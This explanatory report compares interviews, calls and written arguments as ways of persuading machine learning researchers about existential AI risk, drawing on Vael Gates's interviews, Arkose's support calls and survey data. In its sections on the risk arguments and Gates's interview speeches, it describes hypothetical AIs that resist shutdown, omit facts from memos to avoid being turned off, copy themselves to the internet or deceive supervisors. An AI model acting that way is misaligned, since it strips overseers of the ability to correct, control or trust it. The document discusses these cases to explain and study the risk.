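# One-on-one conversations versus written arguments in persuading machine learning researchers about AI risk

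## What is being compared, and how persuasion is measured

People who fear that advanced artificial intelligence could do catastrophic harm have tried to persuade machine learning researchers, who design and train AI systems, to share that concern, either by talking with them one at a time or by giving them something to read. Of the researchers whom Vael Gates interviewed about AI risk in early 2022, 51 percent said five to six months later that the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. But when Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, gave AI experts randomly assigned short passages to read, their opinions shifted so little that chance could account for it.

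The gap between the two figures may come from the conversation, from the people who took part, or from how each researcher measured a change of mind, so the figures alone cannot show that conversation works on researchers and text does not. Gates interviewed people who had agreed to a long talk and asked them whether they had changed their minds. Field's readers had agreed to a short survey, and they rated the same statements before and after reading.

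### The two arguments

In this report, "AI risk" means only the chance that advanced AI causes human extinction, or a permanent loss of human control over the future that would be about as bad. It excludes biased hiring software, fake news and lost jobs, which the term also covers in everyday use. People who argue that AI poses this risk usually rely on two arguments.

One argument starts with how engineers build AI systems. They choose an objective, a score that training pushes the system to improve, instead of writing out its behavior line by line. The score is only a stand-in for what they want, and a system that is very good at raising it may do so in ways nobody intended. In a weak system, someone notices the fault and fixes it, but in a highly capable system that controls something important, the fault could do great damage before anyone corrects it. Researchers use the term "alignment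 problem" for the task of making a system pursue what people actually want.

The other argument concerns the off switch. A system assigned to run a power grid cheaply can't do so once it has been shut down, and the same is true of nearly any job. So a system that can plan ahead has a reason to prevent its own shutdown and to gather resources, even without a fear of death. This is called instrumental convergence, because very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones. The two arguments are stronger together because a badly chosen objective becomes a disaster rather than a nuisance if operators can't stop the system and try again.

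Researchers who reject the arguments reply that engineers will test AI systems before releasing them, that nobody would pick an objective with such consequences, and that people or other AIs will monitor the systems. A persuader has to address replies like these, whether in conversation or in writing.

### What researchers already believe

In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in the newest survey favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. This policy preference suggests unease, but a person can want a slowdown because of fraud or unemployment and still think extinction far-fetched.

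The usual reference point for the probability of the worst outcomes is a 2023 survey by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), who collected answers from 2,778 authors who had published at leading AI venues. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) still uses it, comparing the researchers' answers with those of 241 language models. Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked about extinction in several wordings, and between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes that bad. On the most general wording, which 1,321 people answered, the median was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very large numbers. An older poll, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom,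 2016), is of historical interest only. The experts polled put the chance that machine intelligence would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" at about one in three, but "bad" includes many outcomes short of extinction.

Critics of the 2023 figures complain in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey may have leaned towards alarm. Some readers also suspect that worried researchers were more willing to answer, since only 15 percent of the roughly 20,000 people invited took part. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, answers this suspicion well in its *FAQ*. The invitation did not mention risk, and respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same 5 percent median as everyone else.

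If people who have barely considered a question give the same answer as people who have thought about it, some of the first group are probably guessing. A guess may be easier to shift than a settled opinion, but it may also shift back more easily.

Researchers at University College London asked AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam sorted 3,718 of the answers by topic in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* Existential risk came up in 3.4 percent of them, the control or alignment of AI in 4.0 percent, and malicious use in 10.6 percent. AI Impacts puts the response rate at 4 percent. These results don't contradict the 2023 survey, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and still worry most about disinformation.

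Field's survey of 111 experts shows that whether a researcher counts as a doubter in need of persuading depends on which statement about AI risk the persuader picks. Before reading anything, 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least roughly a fifth of the sample agreed with both statements. And 51 percent expected sufficiently advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, although 63 percent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had heard only the name.

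Field also found that people who knew AI safety concepts better were less likely to call the risks overstated, and suggested that much skepticism comes from unfamiliarity more than from disagreement. If that is right, explaining the arguments should persuade people, whether aloud or in writing, which makes the reading test's weak result more surprising. But the evidence for this explanation is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and calling the risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in answers. Professional safety researchers, who know the terms and are worried, made up about a tenth of the sample and probably account for some of the correlation. People may also read about AI risk because they are already worried about it.

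The audience has changed as well. A researcher who hears the case for AI risk today has quite possibly heard it from colleagues already, which was less likely in early 2022. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request that the US government support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories are volunteers, so their number does not measure what share of the field agrees with them.

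### What a conversation has that a passage lacks

A static text is a written argument that is the same for every reader and cannot reply. One that takes five minutes to read differs from an hour-long conversation in many ways at once.

The most obvious difference between a conversation and a written argument is interactivity. In a conversation, the person can object or ask about something they don't understand, which a reader can't do, and the persuader can respond. Interactivity also lets the persuader tailor the argument, which means fitting its content to the person. Interactivity and tailoring often occur together, but either can occur without the other. For example, a persuader can take questions while following the same script with everyone, and a letter can be tailored to its recipient even though it can't respond to them.

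Conversations may also persuade more people simply because they get more time and attention. An hour-long conversation can cover perhaps ten times as much argument as a five-minute read, and a listener can't skip ahead as easily as a reader can. If this is the only reason conversation works better, a longer text would do nearly as well, provided people finished it.

The messenger may also matter. In a conversation, the researcher can judge whether the other person is competent and honest, and may want to get along with them. Readers have no relationship with a written argument's author, even a famous one. In a conversation the persuader can also listen, which may help even if they say nothing clever about AI. People who feel heard may become less defensive, and people who have to explain their own view aloud sometimes notice a hole in it.

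Finally, the people differ. Anyone who agrees to spend an hour discussing AI risk with a stranger is likely to be more curious about the subject, or more open to it, than a colleague who ignores the invitation. This kind of self-selection can be very strong. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's median estimate for extinction or severe disempowerment was about 50 percent, ten times the median in the 2023 survey of researchers, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. The wording, year and populations also differed, but the Harvard audience was clearly not representative of AI researchers.

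### Three kinds of tailoring

"Tailoring" covers three practices that require knowing different amounts about the person. Suppose a researcher says of a dangerous AI system, "we can just turn it off". Thirty-five percent of Field's respondents agreed with a similar statement.

A persuader who tailors to group traits knows only that the person belongs to a group, in this case researchers who publish on machine learning. Field, citing Gates, says these researchers prefer technical material by other machine learning researchers to philosophical material. So the persuader would describe the off switch as a problem about reward functions, leave out the thought experiments, and give every other machine learning researcher the same version.

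Tailoring to values requires knowing what this person cares about. If the researcher takes pride in careful engineering, the persuader might say that no careful engineer relies on an emergency stop without testing it under the conditions where it will be needed, and that nobody has yet tested one on a system that can anticipate the test. The argument is the same as before, but it now appeals to a standard the researcher already holds.

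Tailoring to a stated objection means answering the specific claim the researcher made. If a researcher says that a dangerous system could be switched off, the persuader can ask who would do it and how they would know when. The persuader can also ask what would happen if the system had behaved well until it had copies running elsewhere, or if switching it off would also take down a hospital network. The researcher may have an answer, such as "we would keep it off the network", and the persuader then has to respond to that.

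Conversation has an obvious advantage only in this last case, and even there a text can partly match it. Objections to AI risk are fairly predictable. Field drew up a list of nine belief statements from the objections in 42 transcripts of Gates's interviews, and a writer could reply to each in a single essay. But the writer can't skip the replies to the eight that a given reader never held, or answer that reader's counterarguments.

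### Measuring a change of mind

Suppose 100 researchers each have a conversation about AI risk. Before it, they rate their agreement with "advanced AI poses a serious risk" on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average is 3.0. Three months later, the average is 3.4. The conversations may have caused the increase, but new AI systems, news stories and talk among colleagues could also have changed opinions during that time. Field mentions that the release of ChatGPT alone changed how close researchers thought human-level AI was.

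A control group helps separate the effect of the conversation from other causes of change. From 200 willing researchers, the experimenter randomly picks 100 to have the conversation. The other 100 have no conversation, or have one about something irrelevant. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should be alike on average in everything else, including their eagerness to discuss AI risk. If the conversation group rises from 3.0 to 3.4 and the control group rises from 3.0 to 3.2, the effect of the conversation is 0.2 points, half of what the before-and-after comparison suggested.

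Researchers often convert such a difference into a standardized effect size, d, so that they can compare studies with different scales. They divide the difference between the two group averages by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread. If the standard deviation here is 1.0 point (it ran from about 1.0 to 1.3 on Field's statements), then d = (3.4 − 3.2) / 1.0 = 0.2, which is conventionally considered a small effect. The average person who had the conversation would then score higher than about 58 percent of the control group, compared with 50 percent if the conversation had no effect.

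Other studies count the people who give a particular answer. If 45 percent of the control group and 53 percent of the conversation group agree with a statement, the effect is 8 percentage points, or a net eight more people agreeing for every hundred conversations. If answers follow a bell curve, this is the same effect as the d of 0.2, though it sounds larger to most people.

An experiment with 100 people in each group that compares only the final averages would probably miss an effect of d = 0.2. Its minimum detectable effect (the smallest true effect that a study would usually find) is a d of about 0.4, and finding 0.2 reliably takes nearly 400 people per group. A result of "no clear effect" in a small study therefore doesn't rule out a modest real one.

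Randomization does not remove demand effects, in which participants shift their answers towards what they think the questioner wants. A researcher who enjoyed an hour with a friendly interviewer can easily guess which answer would please when a later message asks whether the conversation had any lasting effect. The usual precaution is to have someone with no visible link to the conversation ask about beliefs in the middle of a survey on other subjects. In reading experiments, participants who rate the same statement before and after reading a page may repeat their first answer to be consistent, which would hide a real change.

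Averages also hide how change is distributed across people. A rise of 0.2 points could mean that twenty people in a hundred moved up by one point, or that ten moved up by two points, from doubt to agreement, and the rest didn't move. Only the second pattern looks like conversion, a lasting change from doubting to accepting that advanced AI poses serious risk. Showing that a change lasts requires measuring again weeks or months later. Durability is the share of the immediate effect that remains at that point. Self-reported change, a person's own later statement that something affected them, blurs these distinctions, because "yes, it had a lasting effect on my beliefs" could describe a complete reversal or a slight adjustment.

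A researcher may accept the arguments, express interest in working on AI safety, or start a different project, and each can happen without the others. Expressing interest is easy, but changing one's work can risk losing a grant or a supervisor's goodwill, which is one reason to expect fewer people to do it. Of Gates's interviewees, 51 percent reported that the interview affected their beliefs, and 15 percent reported doing something new at work because of it. Someone who was already worried about AI may also switch fields within months because a conversation told them which team was hiring. A program that counts career changes would record that as a success, even though the conversation didn't persuade them that AI is dangerous.

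## Vael Gates's interviews with 97 AI researchers

In February and March 2022, Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University, talked with 97 AI researchers over Zoom for 40 to 60 minutes each and presented the main arguments about AI risk. In July, Gates emailed most of them to ask whether the conversation had changed anything. The 51 percent figure comes from their replies. Gates later founded Arkose, a nonprofit that helps machine learning researchers move into safety work.

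### Who agreed to talk

Five of the 97 were experts Gates sought out individually. The other 92 had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. *Interviews*, the project's index page, describes these 92 as randomly selected, but only the invitations could have been random, because the recipients chose whether to reply. Gates recalled that usually fewer than 5 percent did, which would mean more than 1,800 invitations. Gates thought this self-selection had skewed the sample towards friendly, sociable people with spare time who liked talking about their work, wanted to help, or wanted the money on offer.

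The invitation read like an ordinary request to take part in academic research. It gave a few sample questions, including one about the largest benefits and risks of AI, but did not mention AI safety. Gates (2022) explained in a talk at Stanford that the email left out risks from advanced AI to avoid biasing the sample. This was a good precaution, because it kept curiosity about human extinction from being the reason people took part. It did not correct the tilt towards sociable people, who may be easier to persuade than their colleagues, or may only say they agree out of politeness.

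The interviewees' median age was about 30. Of the 97, 38 were PhD students and three were full professors. Eighty-seven were men, and 57 worked in the United States. About three quarters had heard of AI safety, and 41 percent had heard of AI alignment. In a comment on *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (2022), Gates wrote that most of the conference authors hadn't thought much about the world fifty years ahead, while the five hand-picked experts had thought about alignment an unusual amount.

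A few interviewees already agreed with Gates. In *Interview with David Duvenaud* (Gates, 2022), Duvenaud, a University of Toronto researcher, volunteered before hearing any argument that his worries were much like those of AI safety people. He had read several of their leading writers and guessed that expensive AI systems would start to match people at some intellectual work in five or ten years. He is counted among the 97, although the interview could not have converted him.

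### How an interview went

Gates started with easy questions about what the person worked on, what excited and worried them most about AI, and what the world might look like in fifty years or more. Gates then asked three harder questions, introducing each with a short speech that was much the same for everyone.

The first speech was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Gates defined loosely as AI with the mental abilities to do any present-day job, including running a company. Gates pointed to ten years of progress in deep learning and to GPT-3, a language model that could write, translate and do some coding and mathematics. Gates said that with enough money, talent and better hardware, the field might reach very general systems, or it might hit a ceiling and need a new approach. Gates then asked whether the field would ever reach such systems, and if so, when.

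Gates then asked the person to imagine an AI chief executive told to maximize profit, avoid exploiting people and avoid side effects. Nobody knows how to turn such wishes into mathematics that a system can optimize, so Gates asked what the person thought of the argument that highly intelligent systems will not do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous.

The last of the three covered the argument from instrumental convergence, which Gates called "instrumental incentives". In this scenario, the AI chief executive needs human approval for its big plans and has to summarize each one in a one-page memo. It works out that people shut it down when the memo includes certain facts, so it leaves those facts out, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive. Gates asked whether highly intelligent systems would have an incentive to avoid being shut off, and whether that was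 dangerous.

If time allowed, Gates finished by asking whether the person had heard of AI safety and AI alignment, what would lead them to work on alignment, and whether they had changed their mind about anything during the interview. Some conversations didn't reach these questions because the person had a lot to say about the earlier ones.

The part that varied most was what happened after an objection. In the Stanford talk, Gates went through the common ones and the usual replies:

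- *Something about human biology or creativity makes true AI impossible.* Evolution produced human intelligence, and people are in many ways more efficient engineers than evolution.
- *People have alignment problems too.* Most individuals have far less power than a very advanced AI might have. People also share a biology and much of their culture, so an AI's values could be much stranger than any neighbor's. And since people are the ones building AI, they have a chance to get its values right.
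- *We could physically stop it.* A system that reasons as well as a person might foresee this and copy itself to the internet first.
- *We won't tell it that it can be shut down.* A system that has to operate in the real world would work that out.
- *People will supervise it.* Gates was all for good supervision, but thought that a system able to outthink its supervisor could also deceive them.

Gates conceded more to people who said that nobody can predict how future systems will fail until those systems are closer. Gates agreed that waiting would make sense if AGI were 300 years away, but said it might be 10, 20 or 40 years away. When people brought up consciousness, Gates tried to change the subject, because an AI could be dangerous without being conscious.

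These replies depend little on who is listening. Gates heard the same objections repeatedly and had answers ready, and the project's website now has a written walkthrough of common objections and possible counterarguments. So most of what Gates said could go into a static text, apart from the back-and-forth that followed. For *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Burns also had researchers rate existing texts.

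### One conversation from start to finish

*Interview with cvgig* (2022) is the transcript of a conversation with a computational neuroscientist, whose name Gates replaced with a code. It is useful because the interviewee raised several standard objections and Gates had time to respond.

The neuroscientist expected AGI to take more than fifty years and declined to guess further. They said progress looked exponential, but so does the early part of any curve that later levels off. It also bothered them that researchers don't understand the systems they train. Changes to an image that would never fool a person can make an image-recognition network give an absurd answer, which suggests that the network isn't doing what its makers think. Gates replied that companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI had gotten further than Gates would have expected just by building bigger systems, and might go on making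 surprising progress without understanding what they built. The neuroscientist agreed this was possible and called some of the results extremely impressive, but stayed skeptical. They added that they didn't want to do that kind of work, and that this might be biasing their answer.

The neuroscientist agreed completely on the alignment problem, though their own reason was that no society or company could ever settle on what the AI's objective should be. Gates pointed out that getting an AI to serve a whole society is hard, but getting it to do what even one person wants may be hard too. The neuroscientist agreed with that as well.

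Gates then raised the shutdown argument. The neuroscientist said that everything depended on the objective, that having an AI chief executive maximize profit instead of people's happiness would be ridiculous, and that they certainly wouldn't build one that way. Gates could have answered directly that an AI with the job of making people happy can't do that job after a shutdown either. Instead, after asking about the terms "AI safety" and "AI alignment", Gates restated the argument for an agent pursuing any goal and said that some people considered this a threat to human existence. The neuroscientist answered that unintended consequences would be much worse in a general system than in one that labels images.

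The neuroscientist had already agreed with a good deal when Gates asked what would cause them to work on the problem. They said they would need to be convinced that the field was heading towards existential risk in the next few years. They added that their own area wasn't really contributing to it. Gates agreed that computational neuroscience probably wasn't, said the danger would not come in the next couple of years, and mentioned an estimate of 2060. The neuroscientist said they had their own interests and priorities, and that AI risk was "something to get to eventually".

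The researchers had not particularly changed their minds about anything, but Gates said they often reported enjoying the conversation. Gates's half-joking response was "are you lying?"

The neuroscientist completely agreed with one of the two main arguments for AI risk and still reported no change of mind, so agreement during an interview is weak evidence that someone has been persuaded. They were not working on the problem because they thought it was distant and someone else's job, and Gates, who answered honestly, largely confirmed this. A better argument could not have removed that reason, though a one-sided essay would probably have put more pressure on them.

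### What the researchers thought of the arguments

Three quarters of the interviewees said at some point that AGI would happen eventually. Of these, 32 percent expected it within fifty years and 40 percent in 50 to 200 years, with some people giving more than one answer. Thirty people said at some point that it would never happen, but nine of them also gave a date. Gates's team checked four of the nine, and each had given the date later in the conversation, which suggests that they had moved away from "never". This is the closest the project comes to a change of mind that was observed rather than self-reported. However, it concerns whether AGI is possible, and a person can accept that without thinking AGI is dangerous.

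The interviewees split over both arguments. Of the 95 who responded to the alignment argument, 55 called it valid at some point and 58 called it invalid at some point, so at least 18 said both. Of the 91 who responded to the shutdown argument, 55 called it valid at some point and at least 15 said both. The team counted anyone who ever called an argument valid as accepting it, even if they had also rejected it. Some of those people may have been persuaded during the conversation, while others may have been thinking aloud or agreeing to be polite.

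*Interviews* lists reasons for rejecting the alignment argument, including that researchers will solve the problem in the normal course of developing AI, that people have alignment problems too, and that alignment doesn't have to be perfect. Seventeen interviewees said misuse of AI was the bigger problem, and eleven said other large risks to humanity were worse. Some brought up Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which began partway through the interviews.

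About half of the people who had never heard of AI alignment, 30 in all, called the alignment argument valid at some point. Interest in working on alignment was less common. Of the 55 people with an answer on that question, 13 were potentially interested, and nearly all of those said they would first need to learn more, or would need a specific research question or some incentive.

### The answers recounted

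Gates sent the follow-up email on 29 July 2022 to 86 of the 97. Its first purpose was to ask permission to share their transcripts, which the other eleven, including the neuroscientist, had already given. It also contained two yes-or-no questions: "Did the interview have a lasting effect on your beliefs?" and "Did the interview cause you to take any new actions in your work?" Eighty-two people replied.

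Each percentage in the project has a different denominator, so it helps to also see the same counts as percentages of all 97 interviewees.

| Answer | People | Share of those with an answer | Share of all 97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their mind during the interview | 24 | 41% of 58 | 25% |
| Potentially interested in alignment research | 13 | 24% of 55 | 13% |
| Lasting effect on beliefs | 42 | 51% of 82 | 43% |
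| New action at work | 12 | 15% of 82 | 12% |

The last column counts everyone without an answer as a "no", which is too harsh for lasting effects because eleven of the fifteen missing people never got the question. If only the four who ignored the email count as "no", the share is 42 of 86, or 49 percent. The 95 percent response rate is excellent for this kind of follow-up, and missing replies have hardly inflated the headline figure.

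The sample is small, so the 95 percent confidence intervals, roughly the ranges of true shares that would fit the data, are wide. The interval is 41 to 62 percent for the 42 of 82, 34 to 53 percent for the 42 of 97, and 9 to 24 percent for new actions (12 of 82). These intervals account for chance in who was sampled, but not for any tendency of sociable volunteers to say yes.

The in-interview figure of 41 percent is much less reliable. Gates tended not to ask people whether they had changed their minds if they seemed very unlikely to have done so, especially if they seemed frustrated with the interview, and made it a standard question only in later interviews. The 39 people with no answer therefore probably include many who had not changed their minds, and the true share is likely to be closer to 25 percent than 41. The data on interest in alignment research has the same problem, because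 Gates was less likely to raise the topic with people who had rejected the arguments.

### What a "yes" meant

Gates didn't ask which beliefs the interview had affected, or in which direction. A researcher could truthfully answer yes after deciding that the case for AI risk was weaker than they had thought, or after learning that a community of alignment researchers existed.

Some of the cross-tabulations suggest that people who reported a lasting effect on their beliefs often hadn't been convinced. Nineteen people who had told Gates during the interview that they hadn't changed their mind also answered the July email, and about seven of them reported a lasting effect. So did 21 of the 47 respondents who had called the alignment argument valid (45%) and 21 of the other 35 (60%). If a lasting effect meant being convinced by the argument, the rate should have been higher among those who accepted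 it, not lower, though with so few people a gap of that size could easily be chance. Gates's team took it as a sign that even unconvinced people found the discussion interesting, which seems right.

More predictably, researchers who had accepted the alignment argument were more likely to report a new action. About nine of these 47 did, compared with three of the other 35. Nobody who had denied changing their mind during the interview reported one. But Gates didn't ask what the actions were, so they could range from starting a project to reading a paper.

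The best predictor of a lasting effect was whether people said at the end of the interview that they had changed their minds. Among the 50 people who answered both questions, the correlation between that answer and reporting a lasting effect in July was 0.49. Gates recommends asking the question at the end of a conversation as a quick test of whether it will have an effect. This is reasonable, but both answers were self-reports to the same friendly interviewer, and a person who said yes to be kind in March may well have done so again in July. Politeness could therefore explain part of the correlation.

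Otherwise, Gates found little that predicted who would be affected, despite spending more than forty hours on the relationships between the variables. Neither a person's AGI timeline nor their sympathy for the arguments predicted whether they would later report a lasting effect or a new action. Researchers at higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept both arguments, with a correlation of 0.37, and people who had already heard of AI safety were somewhat more likely to accept them. The team tested a very large number of pairs of variables without adjusting for the number of tests, so a few of the correlations are probably flukes.

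None of the 12 people who took new actions had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview. Seven had said no when the subject came up, and the other five had no recorded answer. Of the 13 who had been potentially interested, 11 replied to the July email, and none of them reported doing anything new.

The result could be due to chance, since zero out of 11 would come up about 15 percent of the time even if interest had nothing to do with action. Gates suspects that many people understood the question about working on alignment as a question about whether their current research had room for a related project. A researcher could say no to that and still change something small later. Almost all of the 12 had never heard of AI alignment before the interview, so perhaps it told them something new. Whatever the explanation, saying "I might be interested" to an interviewer was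 a poor predictor of what people did in the next five months.

### What else could have produced the answers

Gates had no control group, so some of the 42 might have changed their beliefs between March and July 2022 without the interview. ChatGPT came out four months after the follow-up and so played no part, but there was other AI news that spring. In April and May, companies released or announced DALL-E 2, which turns written descriptions into pictures, the large language model PaLM, and Gato, a single system that could play video games, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. Gates noted that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus brought forward their date for a weak form of general AI when these papers appeared. A researcher who had heard the case for fast progress in February might have started to take it seriously after seeing the news in May. It is hard to say whether such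 a person should credit the interview, the news or both, and researchers had to decide this for themselves when they answered the email.

The follow-up was also open to demand effects, since Gates had made the arguments, paid the respondents, and knew who gave each answer. But nearly half of the respondents said no to the question about beliefs, and 85 percent said no to the one about actions. People clearly felt free to disappoint Gates, so politeness can't explain all of the results, though it could explain a good part of the 42 yes answers about beliefs.

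One assistant did most of the tagging of the transcripts, with help and occasional corrections from Gates. Both knew the purpose of the study, and neither checked all of the tags. This weakens the counts of who accepted which argument and, to some extent, of who changed their mind during the interview. The 51 and 15 percent figures are unaffected because they count yes-or-no replies.

Gates could easily have measured the change better by repeating an earlier question in the July email. At the start of the interview, before any of the arguments, 95 of the 97 researchers had said what worried them most about AI. Asking again would have shown how many people who hadn't mentioned loss of control in February brought it up unprompted five months later. That wouldn't have replaced a control group, but it would have shown the direction of the change.

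### Why Gates thinks the conversations worked

Gates and colleagues judged that the interviews had gone well, citing the reports of lasting effects and new actions and the 95 percent who replied. They thought the long one-on-one format was probably one of many reasons for the success.

In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates wrote that established researchers have worked-out views of the world, and that fitting a new idea into those views takes more back-and-forth than it does with a student. Gates therefore expected that changing their minds would take careful effort tailored to the individual, or at least to the type of person. The interviews don't clearly support the claim about seniority, since neither professional rank nor years since starting a PhD correlated noticeably with reporting a lasting effect. But very few of the interviewees were senior, and the sample was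 too small to detect a correlation below about 0.2.

Gates gave at least as much weight to who was making the arguments. Gates saw changing someone's beliefs as a bit like therapy, in that the relationship between the two people affects how open they are, regardless of how good the arguments are. Gates thought it had helped to come across as noticeably friendly, to know both AI and the safety arguments reasonably well, and to have a Stanford position. An interviewer might also need to be somewhat part of the researcher's community, as a colleague or graduate student is.

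These two explanations have different implications for anyone who wants to repeat the project. If researchers were persuaded by answers to their individual objections, a trained stranger with a good list of replies should do about as well as Gates, and a chatbot might too. If they were persuaded because of the relationship, the choice of interviewer matters more than the list. Gates conducted all 97 interviews, so there is no other interviewer to compare with.

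## Arkose's calls and Marius Hobbhahn's conversations with academics

Gates's next project, Arkose, had a second interviewer and a more practical aim. Its staff explained to machine learning professionals why advanced AI might be dangerous, then helped them find ways to work on the problem. Between December 2023 and June 2025, Arkose held calls with 311 professionals, and 78 percent of those who gave feedback said their first call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. Marius Hobbhahn, who talked with between 100 and 200 academics while a student in Germany, also found most of them open to the arguments, but he rarely saw anyone change what they worked on.

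### What happened on a call

Arkose built a list of people with papers at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, all major machine learning conferences, and narrowed it to those who seemed most likely to benefit from a call. It emailed invitations to 200 to 500 of them each week, which led to 179 of the calls. The other participants generally knew more about AI safety already. They applied through Arkose's website or came from organizations such as 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, and MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers.

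Arkose sent nearly the same invitation to everyone, adjusting it only for broad traits such as whether the recipient worked at a university or a company, and did most of the tailoring on the call. With newcomers, staff first explained why people worry about large-scale risks from AI, then discussed safety research related to the person's own, and then went through ways to get involved. They gave people who already knew the arguments specific advice about what safety organizations were looking for.

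When a commenter asked for the pitch, Arkose replied that it varied too much from person to person to summarize, but that it often helped to stress that AI safety is a legitimate field in which people publish at top conferences and win grants. Staff often told professors about funds that were open for applications.

The average call lasted 37 minutes, and 96 percent of participants had only one. Much of the help came afterwards. According to Arkose's *Offering AI safety support calls for ML professionals*, participants could get a list of safety papers in their own research area, introductions to possible mentors and collaborators, and six months of support. Arkose could introduce people to 41 experts, and 114 participants set goals that staff later checked on.

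### What the 78 percent measures

About 162 of the 311 participants, or 52 percent, filled in the feedback form. If 78 percent of those reported acceleration, that is about 126 people, or 41 percent of everyone Arkose talked to. The other 149 people gave no answer, so the true share could be from 41 to 88 percent. It is probably below 78, because people who got little out of a call had less reason to fill in the form. Missing replies could have skewed Gates's follow-up to the 2022 interviews much less, because 95 percent responded.

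The figure is also a forecast, since Arkose asked people right after the call how much they thought it would change their involvement in AI safety work. Such forecasts can be badly wrong. None of the interviewees who told Gates they might be interested in alignment research later reported doing anything new.

Most of the expected changes were small. After 161 calls, Arkose had answers from 86 people. About 62 percent of them expected the call to put them up to three months further ahead, and 14 percent expected to gain three to twelve months. Three people reported a significant change of trajectory, and the number was still three when Arkose had 115 answers.

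Taken literally, an acceleration of two months means that someone who was already going to work on AI safety will now start two months earlier. Some newcomers may have ticked that box just to say that the call was useful. Arkose's published results don't include what participants believed about AI risk before and after the call, so they can't show whether the call changed anyone's mind.

The results do help show whether the conversations depended on Gates, which the 2022 interviews left open. Gates made 153 of the first 223 calls before Victoria Brook took over in mid-2024. Arkose reported in a funding application that 79 percent of people who gave feedback on a call with Gates said it had accelerated their involvement, compared with 76 percent for Brook. Brook's background was in medicine, neuroscience and small AI safety organizations, so a Stanford affiliation was apparently not essential.

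This is weak evidence, because only 38 people had given feedback on Brook's calls and the true difference could easily be 15 points in either direction. The form also measured expected involvement rather than persuasion. Brook was one carefully chosen successor, so the result doesn't show that anyone could do the job. Gates had warned that most people would not be a good fit for outreach to experienced researchers, who have status hierarchies that outsiders don't easily see.

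### Six months later

In the same application, Arkose described 12 replies to a form it sent six months after calls. Five of the 12 people had applied for new jobs because of the call, and three had done research they would not otherwise have done.

These outcomes are much better to measure than a forecast, and the question about research asked people to consider what they would have done without the call. But only 12 people answered, and Arkose didn't say how many had received the form. If 60 had, the share who applied for jobs could be as low as 8 percent (five people), or much higher if the other 48 also applied. People who have done something are also more likely to answer a form about what they have done.

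Six weeks after Arkose introduced people to experts, nine of the 14 who gave feedback had spoken with the expert, and all nine called the connection valuable or extremely valuable. When a commenter later asked whether Arkose had tracked career changes and publications, Arkose pointed to a chart of the six-month answers and said that privacy concerns made it hard to share individual successes.

### Who books a call

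About 2.3 percent of the people Arkose invited responded. At that rate, 179 calls would take at least 7,800 invitations. Few people replied to Gates's interview invitations either, but Gates had offered money and had not mentioned AI safety. Anyone who looked up Arkose before booking a call would have learned that it was a nonprofit devoted to making advanced AI safer.

Arkose's calls included people who did not already agree about AI risk. By Arkose's assessment, 46 percent of the people who came through its emails had no prior knowledge of AI safety, and another 25 percent had heard only vague arguments. These emails accounted for 62 percent of calls at the time, so newcomers from the emails alone made up nearly three in ten of all participants, and more may have arrived by other routes.

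However, a researcher who has never heard of AI safety and agrees to a call about it is probably curious, while one who finds the subject silly will delete the email. Arkose could therefore have talked to hundreds of newcomers without often having to change a skeptic's mind.

The response rate also fell from 2.9 to 1.7 percent after Brook took over. Arkose thought this was partly because Brook lived in Britain, which left Americans with only morning slots, and partly because staff had ranked their contacts in late 2023 and were now contacting the less promising ones. If the ranking did matter, Arkose could partly predict who would be receptive, and we can infer little about the researchers at the bottom of its list from results at the top.

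None of the ten participants quoted on Arkose's archived website said that a call had changed their mind about whether AI is dangerous. Brad Knox, a computer science professor, had already realized that his research vision closely resembled that of the alignment community and needed help finding his way around it. Hannes Whittingham was already planning a career change, and Wolfgang Slany was glad to talk with someone who shared his concerns. One postdoctoral researcher mentioned debating safety issues on the call. Arkose presumably chose quotations that would attract more people like these, so they don't represent everyone it called, but they are consistent with a service that mostly helped interested people get started.

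### Hobbhahn's conversations

Hobbhahn was a doctoral student in Tübingen when he wrote *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (2022). It covers short chats, long discussions, talks to groups, and conversations in front of a poster at two events for doctoral students. Most of the people were PhD students, and only a handful were professors. Hobbhahn reported impressions rather than counts, and had no systematic follow-up. This is weaker evidence that conversation changes minds than Gates's interviews. But Hobbhahn had tried several ways of making the case over the years and could compare them, while Gates gave everyone much the same speeches.

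Hobbhahn mainly advised starting with a technical problem. People were less likely to take him seriously if he opened with human extinction, which struck them as implausible or as a bid for attention. They were more interested when he pointed out that nobody can see how a neural network reaches its answers, or that one may fail in situations unlike its training. One pitch that usually worked was to have them consider how good GPT-3 was and how fast language models were improving, then imagine a similar system in ten years that nobody understood or could control.

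Hobbhahn stopped trying to convince people and instead tried to explain why some researchers were worried, which left his listeners free to draw their own conclusions. When his goal was to convince, most conversations felt like failures, and he was less willing to take criticism seriously because he treated his own view as settled. People who noticed he was trying to persuade them reacted as they would to a salesman.

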